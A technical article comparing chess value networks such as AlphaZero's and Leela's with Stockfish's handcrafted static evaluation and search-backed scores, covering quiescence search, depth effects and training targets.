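# Comparing a chess value network with static and search-backed evaluation

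## Value networks, handcrafted evaluation and the gap between them

A chess engine is a program that analyses chess positions and chooses moves. It has two main parts: an evaluation, which scores how good a position is, and a search, which tries out moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. For decades programmers wrote the evaluation by hand, using ideas that chess teachers also use, such as material, mobility and king safety. In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, whose evaluation is a neural network that learned from games the program played against itself. Such a network scores a position without trying any moves, and the handcrafted ideas explain only part of its score. One possible explanation for the rest is tactics, meaning the consequences of captures, checks and threats, which an ordinary engine finds by searching.

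### What a value network outputs

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's network as a single function, (p, v) = f(s). The input s is the position, with a short history and a few facts such as castling rights. The output v is the expected result of the game for the player to move, with a loss counted as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. The output p is a list of probabilities over moves. A network, or part of one, that produces v is called a value network, and one that produces p is called a policy network. In AlphaZero the two share most of their layers and split at the end into a "value head" and a "policy head". A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output.

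The two heads have different training targets. Training pushes v towards z, the result of the game in which the position occurred, by reducing the squared error (z − v)². It pushes p towards the moves that AlphaZero's search explored most. The value head is therefore trained on the same final result for every position in a game, rather than on a separate score for each position, and has to average over a great many games.

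Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, splits the value into probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Its current design, described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), still does this. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) converts such probabilities into a single number by adding half the draw probability to the win probability. A position with a 50% chance of a win, 30% of a draw and 20% of a loss scores 0.65 on that scale, which runs from 0 to 1, and 0.30 on AlphaZero's. A dead draw and a wild position with equal chances for both sides get the same score.

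### Handcrafted terms and centipawns

A handcrafted evaluation is a weighted sum. Each term φᵢ measures one feature of the position, each weight wᵢ fixes how much that feature counts, and the static evaluation is

score = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ.

The unit is the centipawn, a hundredth of the value of a pawn. On the usual beginner's scale, a knight or bishop is worth 300 centipawns, a rook 500 and a queen 900. If White has won a knight for a pawn and the evaluation deducts 40 for White's exposed king, the score is 300 − 100 − 40 = +160.

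The best-known set of terms belongs to Stockfish, an open-source engine and frequent champion. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) lists the main ones in version 8: material, imbalance (adjustments for particular combinations of pieces), pawns, the placement of each type of piece, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and space. Most have separate values for the middlegame and the endgame. In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added NNUE, a small, fast neural evaluation, and they later dropped the handcrafted one. Researchers still use the old terms because people can understand them. For instance, *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) uses ten of them to describe the positions in which its method gives a player advice.

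Centipawns and expected results are different scales, and the relation between them is curved. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, use a standard conversion from the chess site Lichess:

win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)).

An extra pawn raises the estimated win percentage from 50% to about 59% in a level position, but adds only 1.5 percentage points for a player who is already 800 centipawns ahead.

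### What search adds

*Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) illustrates the limits of static evaluation with the Greek gift, a famous bishop sacrifice. Material is equal and White has perhaps a little more space, so the static terms add up to a small advantage. But after 1.Bxh7+ Kxh7 2.Ng5+, White either gives checkmate or wins material. The resulting positions are easy to evaluate, and carrying their scores back to the original position changes its evaluation from "slightly better" to "much better", even though its static terms are the same. Silver and colleagues note that programmers trust the weighted sum of these terms only in "quiet" positions, with no captures or checks pending, which is why engines first run a quiescence search, a short search of forcing moves.

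Alpha-beta search is the traditional way of carrying scores back from later positions to the current one. It scores the last positions it reaches with the static evaluation, then gives each earlier position the score of the best move for the side to play. This rule is called minimax. Alpha-beta saves work by skipping moves that cannot change the result. Suppose White's first move guarantees +50, and the program then finds that Black can answer the second move in a way that leaves White at −100. White will not choose the second move whatever Black's other answers are worth, so the program skips them. Real engines also cut lines on less certain grounds and follow checks and other sharp moves further than the rest. In 2017 Stockfish searched about 70 million positions a second this way. The resulting search-backed evaluation is still a sum of handcrafted terms, but it comes from a position some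 moves later.

Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero and Leela use, builds its tree one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and favors moves with a high policy probability, a high average value so far and few earlier visits. When it reaches a position new to the tree, the network evaluates that position once, and the resulting v is added to the average of every position along the path. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training. In matches, it plays the move with the most visits. It examines only about 80 thousand positions a second, and it averages their values, whereas alpha-beta search takes the maximum or minimum. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because the network's errors partly cancel over a large tree, while minimax can carry the largest single error to the root.

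### The part that static terms leave over

Take a large set of positions, record v for each, and compute the handcrafted terms for the same positions. A regression then looks for the weights that make the terms predict v as closely as possible. For position n, write vₙ for the network's value, v̂ₙ for the prediction and v̄ for the average value over the whole set. The difference vₙ − v̂ₙ is the residual. The usual summary of the fit is R squared, the share of the variance that the regression explains:

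R² = 1 − Σ(vₙ − v̂ₙ)² / Σ(vₙ − v̄)².

The bottom sum measures how much the values vary, and the top sum measures how much of that variation is left after the prediction. For example, suppose the network's values for four positions are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the predictions are 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The average value is 0.5, the bottom sum is 0.20, the top sum is 0.02, and R² is 0.9. Perfect prediction gives an R² of 1, and predicting the average every time gives 0. "Explains" is used here in the statistical sense, which doesn't imply causation. R² could be 0.9 even if the network computes nothing resembling the terms.

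If static terms leave a sizeable residual, it could reflect tactics. In the Greek gift, for example, v may be high because White won most of the training games that contained such a position. The residual could also reflect positional knowledge that the terms lack. Klein shows a blocked position from a 2008 game in which the engine Rybka, ahead on material, played on to avoid a draw and lost to the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. The pawn structure decided the game, and no quick capture or check would have revealed that. A network could have learned to recognise such structures.

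The network and Stockfish may also weight the terms they share differently. Earlier analysis of AlphaZero's games, which McGrath and colleagues cite, suggested that AlphaZero treats material imbalance differently from Stockfish. If the analyst enters the terms separately, the regression fits new weights for them, and the residual keeps only the differences in weighting that vary from position to position. If the analyst enters Stockfish's total score, Stockfish's weights stay fixed and any difference in weighting remains in the residual. The same is true of search-backed evaluation, because a search returns a total score.

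Finally, the network may be wrong. It learned from noisy results and had to generalise to positions outside its training data, and even a complete set of chess concepts should not be expected to predict its mistakes.

Search helps to tell these apart because the evaluation can stay fixed while search is added. An engine that searches with the same handcrafted terms sees the consequences of moves but gains no new concepts or weights. A residual that shrinks when search-backed scores are used may therefore reflect tactics. This isn't conclusive, because a good pawn structure also turns into extra material if the search goes deep enough. Static evaluation also includes some tactical information. Stockfish's threats term, for example, gives credit for an attack on a piece without trying the capture.

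The answer bears on how far human concepts can explain a program that plays better than any human. McGrath and colleagues chose AlphaZero because it reached its strength without any human games, so nothing forced it to learn human ideas. If the residual is mostly tactical, a chess player could in principle account for most of v with familiar concepts plus calculation that anyone can check on a board. If it is mostly positional, the network may contain chess knowledge that people have not yet put into words, or have never had. The claim that the program plays better than any human applies to the network together with its search. In an engine tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela's value network rated 2418 without tree search, and the same engine rated 2858 with 400 simulations per move.

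### Amortized tactics

Amortization is the standard explanation for how a forward pass could reflect the outcome of a search that never took place. It means doing computation during training so that less is needed at use. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, traces the term to statistical inference, where it means spreading computation over many similar problems. A model learns to map a problem directly to an approximate solution. In one example, the learned model handles a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

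Chess value networks can learn from the results of search. Ruoss and colleagues used the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish computing time to score moves, then trained networks to predict the scores directly. The largest network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the Stockfish setting that produced its training data, so it had learned most but not all of what the search provided. AlphaZero and Leela learn from search less directly. Their training games come from players that search, so a side with a winning combination usually finds it and wins, and the value head learns from the result. On the same puzzles, AlphaZero's value network alone scored 82.0% and Leela's 95.9%, both well above the corresponding policy networks (56.1% and 88.6%). These figures slightly overstate what the value networks can do without search, because choosing a move with one requires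 running it on the position after each legal move, which is already a search one move deep.

Such networks also learn more than tactical skill. Miłosz and colleagues trained a version of Leela's network further on puzzles alone. That version made the largest tactical gains in their study but lost roughly 260 Elo points of playing strength. The result concerns the choice of moves rather than v, but it is a reason to expect that the positional part of the gap is not negligible.

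The network's output can reflect tactical facts, with v high when a winning combination exists and lower when a small change to the position spoils it, even if the network does not calculate lines internally. Calculating the line here would mean internally representing Bxh7+, then the king's capture of the bishop, then Ng5+. A network could instead respond to a bishop aimed at h7, a knight within reach of g5 and a king short of defenders, and be right nearly every time without representing any move.

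The inference fails in the other direction too. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of puzzles in which Leela's inner layers represent the moves of the winning line but the policy head selects a different move. From here on, "amortized tactics" describes only the network's output.

### Three uses of an engine score

The word "target" invites a similar confusion, because researchers use engine scores in three different ways.

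Researchers can try to predict a handcrafted evaluation's score from the network's activations, the numbers that its inner layers compute. McGrath and colleagues did this with the total score of Stockfish 8. A good prediction shows that a layer contains the information in an easily readable form, but not that v depends on it. McGrath and colleagues say that their method measures correlation.

Researchers can compare the score with the network's output. McGrath and colleagues also did this, predicting v from piece counts and then from six of Stockfish's terms. Here the engine supplies the predictors, and v is the statistical target.

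Researchers can instead train the network with the engine's score as the label, as Ruoss and colleagues did with Stockfish 16. Close agreement between the network and the engine then mostly shows that the training worked.

The gap is a property of the network's output, v, so measuring it means predicting v from static and search-backed scores. Networks like AlphaZero's and Leela's suit this comparison best because their value heads learned from the results of games. Stockfish's scores had no part in their training, so any agreement between v and those scores has to come from the chess itself.

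## Producing the scores to compare

The comparison requires a static evaluation, a quiescence score and search-backed scores at increasing depths for each position. Each successive score takes into account moves that the previous one leaves out. The searches could go to depths of 2, 4, 8, 12 and 20 plies, where a ply is one move by one side.

### The quiescence recursion

A static score can be badly wrong halfway through an exchange, so quiescence search gives the side to move a choice. That side can accept the static score, which programmers call "standing pat", or it can make a capture, after which the opponent gets the same choice. Each side takes whichever option is better for it. Let e(s) be the static score of position s from the point of view of the side to move, and let s·c be the position after capture c. The quiescence score is

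q(s) = max( e(s), −q(s·c₁), −q(s·c₂), … ),

with one entry for every available capture. The minus signs are there because a good score for one side is a bad score for the other.

Checks need separate treatment. A player in check has to deal with it at once, so standing pat is not a real option, and the search has to try every legal reply:

```
quiesce(position):
    if the side to move is in check:
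        best  = −infinity
        moves = all legal moves
        if there are no moves: return the checkmate score
    else:
        best  = static(position)
        moves = captures and promotions
    for each move in moves:
        best = max(best, −quiesce(position after move))
    return best
```

This recursion has no depth limit, but it always ends because captures and promotions run out. Checks that capture nothing can continue indefinitely, and lecture notes for UC Irvine's *ICS 180, Winter 1999* (1999) warn that including them can make the recursion infinite. Engines that try such checks usually allow them only at the start of the quiescence search. Engines also differ in which moves they include. *Quiescence Searching*, a textbook section on computer chess, lists promotions, most captures, some checks and some threats to promote a pawn.

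According to the Chessprogramming wiki, standing pat relies on the assumption that the side to move normally has at least one move that keeps its score as high as the static evaluation. The wiki's exception is zugzwang, where every move makes things worse, which happens mostly in endgames. The assumption also fails when the opponent has two threats and one move can't meet both.

Stockfish's quiescence search is less thorough than the one in the pseudocode. *Quiescent Search* (2026), a walk-through of the code, describes three tests that can rule out a capture before the engine tries it. The futility test skips captures that would gain too little to matter. Static exchange evaluation adds up the likely captures on one square and skips a capture if the exchange would lose material. The history test skips moves that have done badly elsewhere in the search. If the tests rule out every capture,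 the engine returns the static score.

Fixed-depth searches have a related weakness, the horizon effect. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Horizon Effect*, it appears when a loss is inevitable but a player can postpone it. Suppose Black's bishop has no escape and White needs four plies to win it. If Black can first attack White's queen with a pawn, White has to respond, which delays the loss of the bishop by two plies. A search that stops before the capture scores a position where Black still has the bishop. Quiescence search doesn't help if the delaying moves are quiet.

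### Two small trees

In the first example, Black has just taken White's queen, so White is 900 centipawns behind. White can take Black's queen in return, which wins back the 900 and puts a rook on a slightly better square, worth another 20. All scores in the tree are from White's point of view.

```
White to move, static score −900
├─ White stands pat                     −900
└─ White recaptures the queen
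   ├─ Black stands pat                   +20
   └─ Black's knight takes a pawn,
      White takes the knight            +220
```

After the recapture, Black can stand pat at +20 or give up a knight for a pawn, which brings White to 20 − 100 + 300 = +220, so Black stands pat. White therefore chooses between standing pat at −900 and recapturing for +20, and the quiescence search returns +20. The static score was wrong by 920 centipawns because it missed an ordinary recapture.

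The second example is a fork, a single move that attacks two pieces. White's knight can jump to a safe square and attack both of Black's rooks. Neither rook has a defender, and Black can save only one.

```
White to move, static score +10
└─ White's knight attacks both rooks     +10
   └─ Black saves one rook               +10
      └─ White takes the other rook     +500
```

The capture gains 500 centipawns, but the knight lands on a poor square, which lowers the score by 10. White has no useful capture in the starting position, so the quiescence score is the same as the static score, +10. A three-ply search covers the whole line and returns +500. A two-ply search followed by a quiescence search also returns +500, because White's last move is a capture. A one-ply search followed by a quiescence search misses the gain, because it is Black's turn after the knight jumps, and Black stands pat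 as if the two threats did not exist.

| Rung | Queen exchange | Fork |
|---|---:|---:|
| Static | −900 | +10 |
| Quiescence | +20 | +10 |
| Depth 1 + quiescence | +20 | +10 |
| Depth 2 + quiescence | +20 | +500 |
| Depth 3 + quiescence | +20 | +500 |

The level of search at which a score jumps therefore suggests the kind of tactic involved. Quiescence search settles unfinished exchanges and finds pieces that the side to move can take for nothing. Forks, pins and other tactics that begin with a quiet move need a few plies of ordinary search, and the Greek gift needs more. A quiescence search limited to captures stops before the non-capturing check Ng5+ and scores White as a bishop down for a pawn, so the sacrifice looks unsound. A three-ply search reaches the check but not the mate or win of material that follows.

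### One evaluation on every rung

A fair comparison has to use the same evaluation at the leaves, the last positions of each search, as it uses for the static score. Write H₀ for the static score from the handcrafted terms, H_d for the score of a search to depth d that uses those terms at its leaves, and N_d for the score of the same search with NNUE at its leaves. Then

N_d − H₀ = (H_d − H₀) + (N_d − H_d).

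H_d − H₀ is the search correction, the quantity of interest. N_d − H_d is the effect of replacing the handcrafted terms with a neural network. An analyst who compares a handcrafted static score with a deep score from current Stockfish sees only the sum of the two, N_d − H₀. If H₀ is +30, H_d is +40 and N_d is +110, the total difference is 80 centipawns, of which search contributed 10.

NNUE would be a poor substitute even if its effect were small on average. It may contain positional knowledge that the handcrafted terms lack. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that NNUE was trained on the scores of moderately deep searches, so it also contains some of the results of search. If a value network agrees better with N_d than with H₀, the reason could be tactics, positional knowledge or both.

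An analyst could also use NNUE for every score in the ladder, including the static one. This would satisfy the same-leaf rule, but the analyst would be answering a different question, because the static score would no longer consist of concepts that a chess player can name.

### Which versions of Stockfish still work

Stockfish's developers call its handcrafted evaluation "classical". Releases up to Stockfish 11 have only this evaluation. Releases 12 to 16 also have a neural network evaluation, with a "Use NNUE" setting to choose between the two. Stockfish 16.1 is the first release without the classical evaluation, and its release notes list "Use NNUE" among the settings the developers removed because they no longer had any effect.

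Sources differ slightly on when Stockfish removed its classical evaluation. The Stockfish wiki, as quoted in the Lichess forum post *SF wiki exploration*, gives August 2023. But Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023), a test page for one development version, records a clean-up "after removal of classical evaluation" on July 13. The Chessprogramming wiki dates Stockfish 16 to June 30, 2023 and Stockfish 16.1 to February 24, 2024. So Stockfish 16 still had the classical evaluation, and development versions from mid-July 2023 onward lack it.

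Stockfish's developers removed the classical evaluation because it added little playing strength. In the change note, which appears in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, they describe it as probably the best of its class, but say it took up about a quarter of the engine's code and added only about 2 Elo. By then Stockfish used it only in positions that a large material advantage had nearly decided, where its speed made up for its inaccuracy. According to the wiki, it is about 250 Elo weaker than NNUE. That weakness is acceptable here because the ladder needs a fixed set of human concepts rather than the best available judgement.

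Stockfish releases that include both evaluations break the same-leaf rule by default. The Chessprogramming wiki describes the hybrid that Stockfish adopted in August 2020, which uses NNUE when material is fairly balanced and the classical evaluation otherwise. A single search can therefore use NNUE to score one line and the classical evaluation to score another in which one side has lost a rook. Setting "Use NNUE" to false prevents this.

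Any release from 12 to 16 then prints the static score and its terms in response to three commands:

```
setoption name Use NNUE value false
position fen [the position in standard notation]
eval
```

According to the source code of Stockfish 12, which Debian hosts, the table has rows for familiar terms, such as material and mobility, and one for "winnable", an adjustment for how easily a player can turn an advantage into a win. Most rows give separate figures for White and Black. To examine a few positions by hand, a reader can use the Stockfish Evaluation Guide, which the Chessprogramming wiki describes as a browser version of the evaluation that breaks each term into its parts.

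The rows don't always add up to the final score. The forum thread *UCI eval command* discusses an endgame with king, bishop and pawn against king whose score was far from the sum of its terms because a special rule for that endgame had replaced the normal calculation. An analyst who wants to use the terms as separate predictors should find and remove such positions.

Stockfish has no command for the quiescence score. One solution is to add a few lines to the source code that call the engine's quiescence routine directly. The call has to start with the widest possible score limits, because otherwise alpha-beta can return a bound instead of an exact score. The other solution is slower but avoids the engine's pruning. It is to write the short recursion above and use Stockfish only for the static scores.

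### Tactics inside the static score

Static evaluation includes some tactics, through terms such as threats. The Stockfish 12 code on Debian gives bonuses for threats in internal units, roughly 200 to a pawn. In the middlegame, a knight or bishop attacking a rook earns 89 units, an attack on an undefended piece earns 69, and a safe pawn attacking a piece earns 173. A pawn that could make such an attack by moving forward also earns a bonus.

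In the fork example, once the knight had jumped, each rook would count as attacked by a knight and as undefended. These bonuses would give White 2 × (89 + 69) = 316 units, or about a pawn and a half, which is about a third of the nearly five pawns that the search finds. One move earlier, the static evaluation would give White no credit for the fork.

The king safety evaluation also takes tactics into account. The code adds points to a "king danger" count for checks the enemy could safely give on the next move, 792 for a knight check and 1,084 for a rook check. These points are not centipawns, and the engine later converts the total into a score.

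The static score includes a threats term, so the search correction understates the role of tactics. Some of the network's tactical judgement will already match the static score, and an analyst will count that part as explained by handcrafted terms. Deleting the threats row from the static score would break the same-leaf rule, because the search would still use threats at its leaves. To measure how much the term contributes, the analyst would have to remove it from the source code, run every rung again, and compare the two ladders.

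### Settings that distort the scores

Positions in check have no static score. The eval command returns "none (in check)" for them, as a user found in *Blind mode tutorial*, a Lichess forum thread, while trying to play a game from static scores alone. The user suggested looking one move deeper, but that would put a search result on the ladder's static rung. It is better to leave these positions out of every rung and report how many there were.

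The scores can also differ in sign. The eval command gives its total from White's point of view, whereas an engine reports search scores from the point of view of the side to move, as AlphaZero's value head does. If the analyst forgets to reverse the sign when Black is to move, half the data will be wrong.

Nominal depth only loosely describes what a search examined. According to the Stockfish FAQ, pruning removes moves that look bad, reductions search doubtful moves to a smaller depth, and extensions search important moves, such as checks, to a greater one. Most lines in a "depth 20" search are much shorter than 20 plies, and some are longer. The FAQ measures the effect with the branching factor, the number of positions searched raised to the power 1/depth. For Stockfish 15.1 this falls to about 1.5 at high depths, while a typical position has 20 to 40 legal moves. A branching factor of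 1.5 gives about 640 million positions at depth 50, a tiny fraction of the full tree. A full search to depth 9 would find any mate in five, but Stockfish can miss short mates until much higher depths. A tactic that first appears at depth 14 therefore isn't necessarily 14 plies long, and different releases search differently at the same nominal depth.

An analyst can limit a search by depth, number of positions (nodes) or time. A depth limit gives every position the same nominal depth, but the engine does far more work in some positions than in others. A node limit makes the work equal, but the search may stop partway through a depth, and it reaches greater depths in simple endgames than in crowded middlegames. A time limit makes the result depend on the computer and whatever else it is running. Depth or node limits give repeatable scores when the engine uses a single processor thread, and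 recording both the depth and the node count for each search lets the analyst check later whether the choice of limit mattered. The FAQ recommends using nearly all available threads for the strongest analysis, but searches with several threads can give a different score each time.

Engines keep earlier scores in a hash table, so if an analyst runs the positions of a game in order, a "depth 4" search may reuse scores from a deeper search of a neighbouring position. Biswas and Regan, in *Quantifying Depth and Complexity of Thinking and Knowledge* (2015), began each position with an empty hash table. In Stockfish, the command "ucinewgame" clears the table.

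Some scores are not centipawns. A forced mate appears as a number of moves. Tablebases, which are databases of solved endgames, cause a similar problem. Since Stockfish 16, a tablebase win has counted as 200 pawns, minus a hundredth of a pawn for each ply needed to reach it, so a won position 50 plies away scores 199.50 in the FAQ's example. In a regression on raw centipawns, one such score would outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. The simplest approach is to switch tablebases off and keep mates in a separate category until all scores are on a common scale.

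Older releases tied the centipawn to the value of a pawn. The FAQ now defines it by results, so that an advantage of one pawn means a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent. All the engine scores being compared should therefore come from a single release.

### How much scores change with depth

Deeper search changes scores systematically. Guid and Bratko (2017), in *Influence of Search Depth on Position Evaluation*, ran Stockfish 8, which has only the classical evaluation, on a large set of positions from real games. As depth increased, the scores of won positions tended to rise and those of lost positions tended to fall. This can happen even in positions without any particular tactic, because a deeper search includes more moves in which a player who is a rook ahead can win further material. Scores from different depths are therefore not directly comparable.

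An earlier experiment with the engine Crafty shows the size of this drift. Crafty searched more than 40,000 positions from world championship games to every depth from 2 to 12 plies, with a quiescence search at the end of each line. In the 6,203 positions that it scored at +2 pawns or more at depth 12, the average score rose from +2.64 in the shallow searches to +3.68 in the deepest. In the 18,038 positions that it scored between 0 and +1 at depth 12, the average barely moved, from +0.36 to +0.39. Part of the rise in the first group comes from sorting the positions by their depth-12 scores, because positions whose scores happened to rise were more likely to end up above +2.

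A stable average can hide large changes in individual positions. In the same 18,038 positions, Crafty changed its choice of best move 36% of the time between depths 2 and 3, and still 23% of the time between depths 11 and 12. *The law of diminishing returns* (Dados, 2002) quotes a post by Ed Schröder, who kept a similar count for the engine Rebel and also found that changes became rarer with depth. Crafty's score for one position, from the 1961 match between Mikhail Botvinnik and Mikhail Tal, went from −1.46 pawns at depth 2 to −0.07 at depth 12, but from depth 4 onward it rose at every even depth and fell at every odd one. Such zigzags are common because the side that makes the last move in a line tends to get an inflated score. Using only even depths avoids most of them.

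To measure how long a good move can look bad as the search deepens, Biswas and Regan ran two classical engines, Stockfish 2.3.1 and 3, at every depth from 1 to 19 on positions from human games. For the move that was best at depth 19, they added up how far it had trailed the leading move at each depth, measured in pawns and scaled down when one side is far ahead. They call the total "swing". A swing of 4 could mean that the best move looked a full pawn worse than another move at four different depths. Across about 155,000 positions from all seven of their groups of games, the swing was below 1 in 59% and at least 4 in 8%. Players rated around 2700 found the best move 72% of the time when its swing was below 1, but only 29% when it was 4 or more.

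These figures suggest that search changes the evaluation little in most positions and a lot in a minority, although swing compares moves with one another and is not the same as the search correction. A sample of a few hundred positions could easily contain too few large changes to measure their effect. Random positions from real games would show how much tactics matter in ordinary play, whereas a collection of puzzles would greatly exaggerate their importance.

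Searching deeper does not always make a score more accurate. Regan (2015), in *Depth of Satisficing*, describes a trap from the 2008 world championship match, in which Vladimir Kramnik took a pawn with 29.Nxd4 against Viswanathan Anand. Stockfish 6 scored the capture as bad for Kramnik at low depths, as good from depth 9 to depth 14, and as bad again from depth 15. The refutation was 34...Ne3, a quiet knight move on the twelfth ply of the line, which gave Black an unstoppable passed pawn. A series of searches that ended at depth 12 would have recorded a change in the wrong direction. Regan notes that engine scores have mostly settled by about depth 20, which makes that a reasonable maximum. Engines expose most human errors at much lower depths. In more than a million moves from 17,500 games, the average depth at which engines exposed players' mistakes increased steadily with rating but was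 barely above 10 for the best players.

Search misjudges some positions at every depth. Guid and Bratko also used the change in scores with depth to look for fortresses, positions in which the weaker side has a defence that the opponent cannot break. The correct result is a draw, but the stronger side's score stays high at every depth, without rising as it would in a won position. If a value network has learned to recognise the fortress, it will disagree with the engine at every depth.

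Stockfish now records the difference between static and searched scores, a feature called correction history. Next Chess Move's *Introduce static evaluation correction history* reproduces the developers' description of the first version. For each pawn structure, the engine stored how far search results had been above or below the static evaluation, giving deeper searches more weight, and used this to adjust later static scores by up to 32 internal units, a small fraction of a pawn. It skipped positions where the best move was a capture. In the first test, the new version won 458 more games than it lost out of 128,672.

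The gain was small, but it shows that part of the gap between static and searched scores is predictable from the pawn structure, even without the most obvious tactical cases. Some of what search adds is therefore likely to be positional. The developers introduced the method after the move to NNUE, so the test doesn't show how large this part is for the handcrafted terms. They have since changed the method to treat positive and negative errors differently (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20251005-0725*, 2025) and to share the stored corrections between threads (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20251223-2042*, 2025). Correction history also complicates a ladder with NNUE on every rung, because the engine alters its static scores during a search and the leaves no longer receive exactly the same evaluation as the bottom rung.

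## How the training target affects the tactics a network contains

An analyst can compare the ladder of scores with any network that rates positions, but the result depends largely on the choice of network. The value heads of AlphaZero and Leela learned from the results of games between players that search, so those results already reflect the outcome of many tactics. An NNUE network runs inside a search that handles captures, and its developers often remove tactical positions from the training data.

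### A rough model

A simple model shows what to expect. Take positions with the same static score, and let C be the search correction in each, measured on the 0-to-1 scale of expected results. Suppose that players in the training games carry out an available tactic with probability p. The average result in such a position then rises by p × C, because some players miss the tactic and get an ordinary result. Training with squared error pulls the network's value towards the average result over all the positions that the network cannot tell apart. Let r be the share of the variance in C that the network can distinguish, from 0 if its output carries no information about C to 1 if it identifies C exactly. On average, each unit of search correction then raises the value by

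a = p × r.

For example, suppose that half of the positions contain a combination worth 0.4, the other half look similar but contain none, and the players find the combination 90% of the time. A network that separates the two kinds perfectly values the first kind 0.36 higher, so a is 0.9. A weaker network might sort the positions into two equal groups, with a combination in 80% of one group and 20% of the other. Then r is 0.36 and a is 0.32. This network sorts four out of five positions correctly but reflects only about a third of the search correction, because it undervalues sound combinations and overvalues unsound ones.

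Longer combinations are harder for the players to find and for the network to recognise, so both p and r should fall with length. The formula is still useful because it separates p, which depends mostly on the training target, from r, which depends mostly on the network's size and design and the choice of training positions.

### Learning from game results

Monroe and colleagues trained a Leela network with 191 million parameters, which they call Leela-CF, on self-play games from April 2024. The players in those games searched 600 nodes per move.

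Searches of this size find most ordinary tactics. In tests by Ruoss and colleagues, an earlier Leela network solved 99.6% of the puzzles with 400 simulations per move, and AlphaZero solved 95.6%. For such tactics, p is probably close to 1 in the later stages of training.

A game result can even reflect tactics that no single search found. Both players search again after every move, so the result depends on far more calculation than one 600-node search of the original position. But the result can reflect a combination only if a player chooses its first move. Sandmann and colleagues reran the self-play search with the settings that had produced their Leela network's training data, and found puzzles in which it spent few visits on the solution. In most of these, the value head rated the position after the solution as losing. An error like this can persist because the players avoid the move,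 so no game result corrects the value.

Self-play also adds its own noise. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes a small AlphaZero-style system that trained for 2.5 days on eight graphics processors. The system chooses moves with some randomness so that the games differ, but this can occasionally make a player give up a winning position. Players can also resign, and a mistaken resignation labels a drawn or winning position as lost. To estimate how often that happens, the system plays 20% of games to the end even when a player would have resigned. It then sets the resignation threshold so that the upper confidence limit on the rate of mistaken resignations is at most 2.5%.

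Braun also compared a search at training depth, 600 visits, with a 10,000-visit search. The two chose the same best move in 72.4% of positions. The rate of missed tactics is probably much lower than the remaining 27.6%, since many positions have several moves of similar value.

The target differs between systems. Braun's system blends a small part of the search's own value into the game result and softens the result for positions far from the end of the game. It also selects 70% of its training examples with a preference for positions where search changed the network's move probabilities most. Many of these positions are probably tactical, so the network gets extra practice at tactics, which may raise r. An analyst should therefore check how a network's developers built its target, even if they describe it as "AlphaZero-style".

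Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network further with another target. They pushed the value of each position towards the value of the position after the next move, reversing the sign of the advantage because the other player is then to move. Repeated often enough, this passes the effect of a tactic back one ply at a time without any search. They report that the value head was already nearly consistent before this training, meaning its values before and after a move agreed on average. It could still have made large errors in individual tactical positions.

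The same study roughly shows how r falls with the length of a tactic. Using only the policy head, the original Leela network solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. A longer mate requires more correct moves in a row, but this explains little of the decline. If the network found every move as reliably as it finds a mate in one, it would still solve 99.7% of the mates in five. The value head may do better than these figures suggest, because it can rate a position as winning without identifying the mating move, and a player who can force mate is often winning even without the mate.

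For AlphaZero and Leela, the model therefore predicts that *a* will be high for exchanges and short tactics and lower for long combinations. In the regression, most of the benefit of search should come at the quiescence rung and the first few depths. If it came mainly between depths 12 and 20, tactics would be a less convincing explanation.

### Search scores as targets in older programs

Programmers trained evaluations on search scores long before neural networks became dominant in chess. Veness, Silver and colleagues (2009), in *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search*, trace the idea to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program. The idea is appealing, they explain, because if a new static evaluation matched the result of a search to depth D with the old one, then a search to depth k with the new evaluation would be equivalent to a search to depth k + D with the old one.

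The main methods differ in which position's score they adjust and what they adjust it towards. Let sₜ be the current position in a game and sₜ₊₁ the position at the next step. As before, H₀ is the static score, a sum of features φᵢ with weights wᵢ, and H_D is the score of a search to depth D. The step size η controls how far each update moves the weights.

TD-Leaf, which Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver introduced in 1998 with their program KnightCap, uses the update

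wᵢ ← wᵢ + η [H_D(sₜ₊₁) − H_D(sₜ)] φᵢ(ℓₜ),

where ℓₜ is the last position of the best line that the search found from sₜ. If the next search gives a higher score than the current one, the program raises its static score for that final position.

Veness and colleagues proposed RootStrap, which adjusts the current position instead:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η [H_D(sₜ) − H₀(sₜ)] φᵢ(sₜ).

The expression in square brackets is the search correction. RootStrap trains the static evaluation to include this correction, so that a static score reflects the tactics available in the position. TD-Leaf does not train for this directly. It adjusts the evaluations of positions at the ends of lines, after the search has played out the captures.

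Their other method, TreeStrap, does the same for every position in the search tree:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η Σₛ [V(s) − H₀(s)] φᵢ(s),

where V(s) is the value that the search from sₜ gave to position s. Alpha-beta search complicates this because it finds only an upper or lower limit for most positions. TreeStrap then changes the weights only if the static score lies outside the limit. If the search shows that a position is worth at least +200 and the static score is +50, the update raises the score. If the static score is already +300, the update leaves it alone.

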